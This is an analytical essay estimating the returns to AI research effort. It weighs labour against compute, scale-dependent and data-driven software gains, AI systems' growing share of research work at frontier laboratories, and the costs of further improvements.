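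Neither version is clearly right. If raw computing were the correct input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ. The estimate changed completely, which counts against the first version. The second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its published models. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant for a decade. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the second version's very close fit is poor evidence for it.

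The ratio of one third comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for that year implies OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on its final training runs. An error in the ratio that was the same every year would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort both of them.

Whitfill and Wu report that their results held up when they changed the sample or the way they measured prices and wages, but the first version was less stable than the second, in which σ stayed near or below zero throughout. With data from 2020 onwards, the first version gave a σ of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values well below 1. A different calculation of computing prices gave 0.89, and a value below 1 means there is a limit to what more effort can achieve.

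Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose experiments in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. AI systems could supply the labour more cheaply than people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey would probably show little except whether σ is close to zero. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling labour raises effort by 38 percent if σ is 0.7 and by 47 percent if σ is 2.58, and few managers could tell those increases apart. With a hundred times the labour, effort would rise 3.7-fold if σ is 0.7 and about 35-fold if it is 2.58. An experiment with AI workers could test increases in labour that large.

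### The return to labour alone

If σ is 1, correcting r for fixed computing power is simple. Labour's weight is 1 − γ, so 1 percent more labour raises research effort by 1 − γ percent, and the long-run return to labour alone is

(1 − γ) × r

With computing at two thirds of research spending, r for labour alone is a third of its full value. The r of 0.96 estimated from OpenAI's staff and computing falls to 0.32, so doubling the number of researchers without adding chips would eventually make software only 25 percent more efficient, compared with 95 percent if both inputs doubled. Even an r of 2, which tenfold software progress a year would imply, falls to 0.67. For AI labour to produce accelerating progress on fixed chips, r would have to exceed 3.

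A weight of one half, which is closer to the 2026 company filings, lowers that threshold to 2. Forethought in effect used this weight when it reduced its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. If σ isn't 1, either correction holds only for small changes from today's mix of inputs. As AI workers become abundant, the return to labour rises towards the full r if σ is above 1, because labour accounts for a growing share of research effort, and falls towards zero if σ is below 1.

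Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give labour a far higher weight, 0.8, and computing only 0.2:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A here stands for productivity that the two inputs don't explain. Douglas and Verstyuk measured output in several ways, including AI papers, patents, chess ratings and an index of results on thousands of AI benchmarks. The weights come from American industry statistics, in which pay makes up about 80 percent of the value added by research and development companies. They did not adjust the weights to fit the AI data, yet the equation followed most of their measures reasonably well over several decades.

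They still conclude that Moore's law was the main driver of progress. An input with a small weight can contribute most of the growth if it grows much faster than the others. For example, if computing power has a weight of 0.2 and grows 35 percent a year, it contributes 7 percentage points of growth, while a workforce with a weight of 0.8 that grows 3 percent a year contributes only 2.4. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years and computing power about every two, so papers and patents grew about a fifth as fast. Growth in computing power alone would produce that ratio if its weight were 0.2.

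The labour weight of 0.8 may not suit today's leading AI laboratories, because it describes research companies in general, which spend most of their money on people. AI laboratories spend half or more of theirs on computing. Douglas and Verstyuk also assumed that AI used a constant share of the country's computing power. But Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022, so AI's share was probably rising quickly. AI benchmark results doubled every two and a half to three years, faster than the equation predicted, and faster growth in AI computing could explain some of the difference.

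Many researchers used to agree that people mattered most. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 researchers for *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), and they put talent ahead of computing power. The survey covered the AI field broadly, so its results apply more to ordinary research projects than to the few companies that train the largest models.

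### Whether more labour could overcome a shortage of chips

Economists have estimated σ for labour and capital in many industries, and one well-known figure for American manufacturing is 0.7. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion have applied such figures to AI research and concluded that a shortage of computing power would soon stop progress from accelerating. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument and several replies.

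If the supply of chips is fixed, labour is unlimited and λ is 1, the formula limits the pace of progress to γ^(1/ρ) times today's pace. Forethought calculated this limit with equal weights on labour and computing. Raising the weight on computing, γ, to two thirds lowers the limit considerably.

| σ | Fastest pace, computing's weight 1/2 | Fastest pace, computing's weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times |
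| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

Forethought considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. Unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, think of better ideas and make all their code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such options, so figures from manufacturing probably make AI research look more constrained than it is. Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, but it derives this range from a guess about the ceiling, so the range is no more reliable than that guess.

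The manufacturing estimates have other weaknesses. They typically use data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers rather than better ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best. Better researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing their experiments well, and AI systems have begun to do this too.

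Forethought also argues that the true constraint is experiments, not chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so both inputs would grow during a software explosion. This answers the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model but not the second, because better software makes experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same factor, leaving the number of frontier-sized experiments unchanged.

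Forethought has two answers to this. One is that researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments much smaller than the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this with a multiplier. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. A constant multiplier does not change σ, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments would steadily loosen the constraint.

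The other answer is that software progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed. This argument is good if the measured progress came from new research, but much weaker if larger training runs produced a large part of it, because software could then appear to improve at a steady rate while researchers discovered less.

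Forethought put the overall chance of a very fast explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining it as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. It expected a shortage of computing power to matter mainly in the later stages, but its own formula implies some effect earlier. With equal weights and a thousand times the labour, progress would be 32 times as fast if σ is 1 and about 10 times if σ is 0.83.

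### Gains that grow with the training run

A scale-dependent gain is a software improvement that saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The most important example is probably the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of the earlier words. A transformer can use any earlier word in the text directly.

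Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In the first version of their results, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in training runs of about 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ calculations, roughly the size they assumed for leading training runs in 2025, gave a gain of over 20,000-fold.

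This can make old discoveries look like continuing progress. Suppose researchers had stopped working on software after inventing the transformer in 2017. Companies that kept enlarging their training runs would still have seen the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow every year. Anyone comparing their models with those from before 2017 would have recorded rapid software progress.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain came from two changes, the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. Developers had been following a rule, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, that made large models too big for the amount of text they learned from. The new rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it. The two rules recommend increasingly different models as compute grows, so following the better one saves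 more compute at larger scales.

A revised version of the study breaks down the gain from 2012 to 2023 for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² calculations.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that save about the same proportion at every size | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold progress a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same years, which is 6.5 times as large. Better data, improvements that the study didn't cover and errors in the extrapolation could all explain the difference.

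The other innovations contributed little. Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. It needed 17 percent more without a newer formula inside each layer, and 44 percent more without a newer way of marking word order. Multiplying together the measured gains since the original transformer predicted a 3.4-fold improvement, but reversing four of the changes at once raised the compute needed only 1.3-fold. The parts of a modern model are probably suited to one another, so reversing one change alone exaggerates its benefit. In the same way, a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

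Developers with little computing power therefore gained much less from research than the usual estimates imply. The study suggests that algorithms for training runs of 10¹⁶ calculations may have become only about 20 times as efficient in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give.

The main objection is to the study's extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments went up to only 10¹⁸ calculations, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern runs of 10²³. The results are extrapolated across at least five orders of magnitude, and the way gains depend on scale might change over that range. Between the two measurements in the study's first version, the transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the gain at 10²³ would be about 14,000-fold,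 but it would be about 3,300-fold if the true rate were 2.1 and about 63,000-fold if it were 3.3. The study's estimate for 2023 fell by half between versions, from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold.

The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well and nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale across the range they tested, so the evidence that some gains depend on scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large those gains are at the frontier.

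Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the study to estimate how much more efficient software would have become if training runs had stayed the same size. From 2017 to 2025, software became 21,400 times as efficient for training runs that kept growing, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. For runs fixed at 10¹⁸ calculations, it became only 155 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress at that size has been much slower since.

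A 155-fold gain in eight years is a continuous growth rate of 0.63 a year. Dividing this by the 1.15 growth rate of OpenAI's research effort gives an r of 0.55 for training runs of fixed size. If experimental compute were also fixed, and had a weight of two thirds with a σ of 1, the return to labour would be about 0.18. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from different years and leave out the refinement of models after the first stage of training. But they show how much lower the return to labour alone could be than the return to all inputs.

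Past research may be a poor guide to what researchers would do with fixed compute, though. Researchers expected training runs to keep growing, so they looked for methods that work well in large ones. In 2017, they had little reason to perfect a method that would save a lot of compute at 10¹⁸ calculations and none at 10²³. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would turn to improvements that help at the existing size, and they might find many that nobody has looked for. Nobody has tested this, and past data can't show whether it's true because training compute grew throughout the period.

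Forethought adds that larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible. Methods that would be useless in small models may remain undiscovered at the current scale, so researchers with a fixed but very large amount of compute might still have plenty to find. Scale dependence could therefore make a software explosion either less or more likely. Its implication for regulation is clearer, since a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer if software improves slowly at a fixed size.

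The measured gain also depends on the model chosen for comparison. One newer design, the mixture of experts, activates only some of a model's weights for each word. If it always halves the compute needed, a series of ever-larger models using it shows no progress relative to ordinary transformers but, by the study's calculation, progress of 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. The gain from this design may not be constant, however. Forethought cites two later studies in which it grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² calculations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

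Scale dependence can't explain all software progress. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more natural explanation for that improvement.

### Better training data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that forecasters label as algorithmic any improvement that compute doesn't explain, though much of it comes from data. Qwen3, a Chinese family of models from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. According to Millidge, this is mainly because Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics problems, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008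 better, but nobody tests models on these.

Epoch AI finds the argument most convincing for synthetic data, which AI models generate, and for distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of the original's training compute. Such gains could account for a large part of measured progress, although some studies found rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models.

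Millidge offered the claim as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed a test. Researchers could train old and new model designs on both old and new data, using the same compute each time, and see whether the new designs or the new data helped more.

Patel and Han ran a test of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a published training method and a public text collection for each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, combined them in small training runs, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. The methods ranged from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The data ranged from web pages that Reddit users had recommended to a much larger collection that a trained program had filtered for quality. In runs of 10¹⁹ calculations, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made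 it 3.7 times as efficient.

The gains from newer methods and newer data overlap. If they multiplied, the newest method with the newest data would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest method with the oldest data. The measured improvement was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But that result covers only scores at one size of training run, and it doesn't mean that the savings in compute multiply.

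The result is also compatible with the importance of the transformer. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison starts after the biggest change in Gundlach and colleagues' study. Patel and Han also chose the best balance of model size and text for every combination, so their comparison excludes the benefit of Chinchilla scaling. Their experiment therefore compares data with the smaller improvements in method that remained.

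Methods could matter more relative to data in larger models. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from worse material without much harm. Forethought mentions research in which filtering helped small training runs but hurt sufficiently large ones. Many improvements in method also make large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. On the other hand, Patel and Han left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, which may be among the most valuable data that companies now use.

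Data probably explains more of the progress in estimates based on benchmark scores than in Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate, which is based on how well models predict ordinary text. Training on exam-style questions does little to improve those predictions.

Data is important, but including it in research effort would lower r only slightly. Millidge estimated that two large data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and guessed that spending on data was growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on computing. If data made up a tenth of research spending and grew 3.5-fold a year, OpenAI's research effort would have grown by 1.16 a year instead of 1.15, and r would fall from 0.96 to 0.95.

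Data matters more for what happens if AI systems take over research. They would be well suited to some data work, such as finding better ways to filter text, because a researcher can test a new filter by training small models on the results. But the collections in Patel and Han's experiment were mostly selections from the same archive of the web, and there is a limit to how much better selection can improve a fixed stock of text. Other data takes time to gather because people have to produce it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems would need millions of recordings of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

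## AI systems as research workers

A laboratory that wants more human researchers has to find them, outbid other employers and wait while they learn the job. It can get more AI labour within a day by running its models on more chips. It also gets more whenever it trains a better model, even if it buys no chips. The amount of research a dollar buys therefore depends on how good the technology already is.

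Cunningham and colleagues write the supply of AI labour as

N = K × C^γ

K is inference compute, C is capability, and γ (gamma) sets how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. If C is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. One more index point then adds as much AI labour as running 16 to 35 percent more copies. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the AI labour available from a fixed stock of chips would grow 8- to 67-fold a year. These figures are rough because γ combines two studies that used different tasks, and the models they used are now old.

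A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and running experiments, because a chip can't do both at the same time.

### How much AI labour companies buy

Outsiders don't know what share of OpenAI's research compute goes to its internal coding models. OpenAI reported that the share rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but this shows only that it started at 1 percent or less, since a share can't exceed 100 percent.

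How much AI labour has raised research effort depends heavily on the missing number. If AI labour rose from 0.05 to 5 percent of OpenAI's research spending, the cost-share rule, using the average of the two shares, implies that research effort grew by about 12 percent. If it rose from 0.25 to 25 percent, effort grew by nearly 80 percent. For comparison, staff and experimental compute that triple every year raise effort by 73 percent in six months.

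Anthropic has published more about what its AI systems do than about what they cost. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines, not their quality.

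Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

A more direct measure is the share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

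### Trials and surveys

In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. On average, their estimates of the effect on their time were 40 percentage points too optimistic. The trial had only 16 developers, and the tools they used are now far out of date.

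A follow-up by METR (2026) did not give a reliable figure. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. If developers mainly dropped the tasks that were slowest without AI, the trial would understate AI's benefit.

Survey estimates are much higher. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their output, depending on the wording of the question.

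AI increases the speed of research work more than its value, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher used to do 40 hours of important work a week. With AI she does the same work in 25 hours and spends the other 15 building charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40, a threefold gain in speed. But if an hour of building charts by hand is worth a tenth as much as an hour of her main work, the value of her week's work has risen by only 20 percent.

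People may overstate the gain in value too. Seven respondents put it at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was also far from random.

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have done anyway, which should exclude most of the work they did only because AI was available, such as extra charts. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) had earlier criticised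 a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI makes researchers much more productive, models should improve faster. METR spent 11 weeks looking for this effect inside Anthropic and published its results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

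The public evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, the pace of software progress has to more than double. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase. Software progress also depends on experimental compute as well as labour. If labour has a weight of one half and experimental compute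 does not change, researchers have to become four to nine times as productive. They then use up the easier improvements sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelvefold.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. For software progress to become 2.5 times as fast with the same experimental compute, labour would have to become 5.3 times as productive. If experimental compute had also doubled, 3 times would be enough. Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 percent to less than half when he accounts for this growth in compute.

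### Choosing experiments

Anthropic described research judgement, including choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, as an area where people still had the advantage in spring 2026. It had tested part of this by taking 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and prompting models to suggest a better next step. Another model, with access to how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But when Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a strong move, models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

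Better judgement could partly make up for a shortage of chips. Choosing experiments twice as efficiently would be similar to having twice as many chips to run them. If computing has a weight of one half to two thirds in research effort, this would raise research effort by about 40 to 60 percent.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI's contribution was large enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. As in the simpler feedback loop, progress accelerates if r times the effect of better software on research effort is greater than 1. They split that effect in two, which makes the condition a product of three elasticities:

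r × (effect of capability on effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

One calculation sets r, the returns to research effort, at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. It uses 6.5 for the effect of software on capability, which is the number of capability index points associated with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. The effect of capability on effort therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each additional index point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

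For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had made research four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have raised productivity by ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent. This is an upper estimate, because the staff probably overestimated the gain and because labour is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and each point adds about 4 percent.

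Each of the three inputs is weak. The value of r relies on software data that end in 2023. If software really improved tenfold a year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. But tenfold software progress, together with 4.4-fold growth in training compute, should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, and the index rose by only 14. Reducing the 6.5 to match the index's actual pace puts the threshold at 13 percent.

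The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Applying it to software assumes that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute. This assumption fails when efficiency gains depend on scale, but Cunningham and colleagues still consider 6.5 the best-measured of the three inputs.

They found almost no evidence on how much capability adds to effort. Their formula for AI labour gives another way to estimate this, which is to multiply γ by AI labour's share of research spending. If γ is 0.3, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. These results make the threshold look distant, but they rely on the outdated estimates of γ and assume that laboratories already spend the right amount on AI labour.

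The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year, and newer models may add more per point. Between March and October 2026, the gain that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about fourfold to twelvefold. If their best model improved by 8 points, in line with the index's overall pace, each point added about 14 percent. If it improved twice as fast, as METR's assessment suggests, each point added only about 7 percent. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they did not rule this out for the near future.

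Chan and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, judged that the available evidence is consistent with an intelligence explosion. They agree that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold and think newer systems are probably approaching it. They are more optimistic about how fast AI could progress mostly because they consider a later stage, when AI systems do all the research. By then, they estimate, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and progress would accelerate if r were above 1 and nothing else held it back. The calibration instead measures how much AI adds while people still do much of the work.

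It is uncertain whether AI systems will reach that stage. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they also note that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### Easy improvements and hard tasks

AI workers might speed up research for a while and then run out of improvements they can find. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe this in their 2026 apple-picking model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises the model as one in which AI labour is abundant but can pick apples only up to a certain height.

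Suppose a training program has 1,000 possible improvements, each of which would make training 0.1 percent more efficient, and today's AI systems can find 300 of them. They find all 300 in a month, which makes training 35 percent more efficient, and then can find no more. Ten times as many AI systems might finish in days, but the gain would still be 35 percent. That gain is worth about two index points by the 6.5 figure. The AI systems can repeat it only if a model two points better can find roughly another 300 improvements.

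AI systems do best on tasks with a clear score, but some of these tasks leave limited room for improvement. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at 50 percent efficiency can at most double in speed. Similarly, if two necessary steps each use half the compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only halves the total.

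METR's assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which is evidence against an early slowdown. But outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Progress could also slow because AI systems can't do every kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2025 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who developed the standard growth equation) to make this point. If AI can help with only some parts of research, running more of it without adding people brings smaller and smaller gains. For example, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would be ten times as fast, and adding more AI labour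 couldn't speed it up further. Anthropic already has this problem, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Tadepalli's model combines limits on what AI can do with limits on how much of it a laboratory can run. Progress keeps accelerating on fixed chips only if AI systems take over new tasks fast enough and the computing power needed to run them falls fast enough. Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. He estimates r at 3.45 for taking over tasks (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

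Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, and including them could lower that figure. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, acceleration never sustained itself, while in the fastest fifth it did in 85 percent of simulations.

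## What a given improvement costs and how precisely this is known

The cost of an improvement is the money needed to raise the level of a technology by a given factor, including money spent on ideas that failed. Using company accounts, we can estimate the research cost of doubling chip density to within a factor of about three. Under plausible assumptions, a tenfold gain in AI software could cost anywhere from $8 billion to $340 billion.

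### Average cost, the next step and copying

Suppose a company spends $100 million to double a program's efficiency, $150 million to double it again and $225 million to double it a third time. The average cost is $158 million per doubling, but if the pattern continues, the next doubling will cost $338 million. A competitor that reads the company's papers might reach the same efficiency for $20 million, because it doesn't have to repeat the company's failed attempts.

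The average cost of an improvement is the easiest to calculate, because it requires only total spending and total progress, but a company planning next year's budget needs the cost of the next improvement. The gap between the two costs depends on r. In steady growth, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before, which is 15 percent more if r is 5 and twice as much if r is 1.

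In 2020, OpenAI described progress in some kinds of AI as having two stages. A new capability first takes a great deal of computing, and refined versions then need much less. For example, its program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and three months later a retrained version surpassed it with a fifth of the training compute.

### Doubling chip density

Transistor density has grown at a continuous rate of about 25 percent a year since 1971, so it doubles about every 2.8 years. Multiplying a year's research spending by 2.8 gives the average cost of a doubling at that year's level of spending.

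| Companies counted | Year | Research spending | Research cost of one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and ASML | 2014 | $3.3 billion | $9 billion |
| TSMC and ASML | 2024 | $11.1 billion | $31 billion |
| TSMC, ASML, Intel and Nvidia | 2014 | $16.2 billion | $45 billion |
| TSMC, ASML, Intel and Nvidia | 2024 | $40.5 billion | $112 billion |

The recent price is probably between $31 billion and $112 billion. The lower figure leaves out spending by other companies that help shrink transistors, while the higher one includes spending on Nvidia's software and other work unrelated to density. If density now grows only 20 percent a year, as it did between Nvidia's A100 and H100, both figures rise by a quarter.

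The cost per doubling in 1971 is less certain. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Dividing the four-company figure for 2014 by 18 gives about $2.5 billion at 2014 wages. The true cost was probably higher, because the 2014 figure covers only four companies and Bloom and colleagues counted 41.

If r is 2.8, as estimated from TSMC and ASML, each doubling takes about 28 percent more effort than the last. If one doubling costs $31 billion, the next will cost about $40 billion at the same wages. Factories add more to the cost than research does. TSMC's capital spending in 2024 comes to $83 billion per doubling, although the factories it pays for also make the chips TSMC sells.

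### Buying a better model with computing power

A laboratory can also get a better model by training a bigger one, without discovering anything new. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten times the compute would therefore add about 15 points, roughly a year of progress at the recent pace.

The same gain costs more when the starting run is larger. Epoch AI's estimates for the final training run of GPT-4.5 centre on about $390 million. A run ten times as large would cost $3.9 billion at the same price per calculation, so the 15-point gain would cost an extra $3.5 billion. The next 15 points would cost a further $35 billion. A single point requires about 17 percent more compute, which adds $65 million to a $390 million run and $650 million to a $3.9 billion one.

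This calculation may overstate how much extra compute raises the index. If software has improved tenfold a year, the index's recent pace implies that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute added only 3.7 points. At that rate, 15 points would take 58 times the compute and cost an extra $22 billion. Buying so many chips at once might also raise their price, and a larger model costs more to run for customers.

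### Paying for a tenfold software gain

No laboratory publishes what it pays for a given gain in software efficiency. An illustrative case shows how much the answer depends on the rate of progress. Suppose research spending starts at $10 billion a year and triples yearly, while software improves by a constant factor g each year. The time needed for a tenfold gain is

T = ln 10 / ln g

and adding up the spending over that time gives

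cost = $10 billion × (3^T − 1) / ln 3

The next tenfold gain takes as long as the last but costs 3^T times as much, because the starting budget is 3^T times as large.

| Software progress per year | Time for a tenfold gain | Cost of the first tenfold gain | Cost of the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | $341 billion | $13 trillion |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | $82 billion | $820 billion |
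| 10-fold | 1 year | $18 billion | $55 billion |
| 50-fold | 7 months | $8 billion | $16 billion |

The cost varies more than the rate of progress does because slow progress pushes most of the work into later years, when budgets are much larger. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to costs from $33 billion to $630 billion.

Tripling is a reasonable guess for the growth of spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, though that total includes the cost of serving customers. The starting budget is out of date for the largest companies. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026 alone. Starting at $20 billion a year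 would double every cost in the table.

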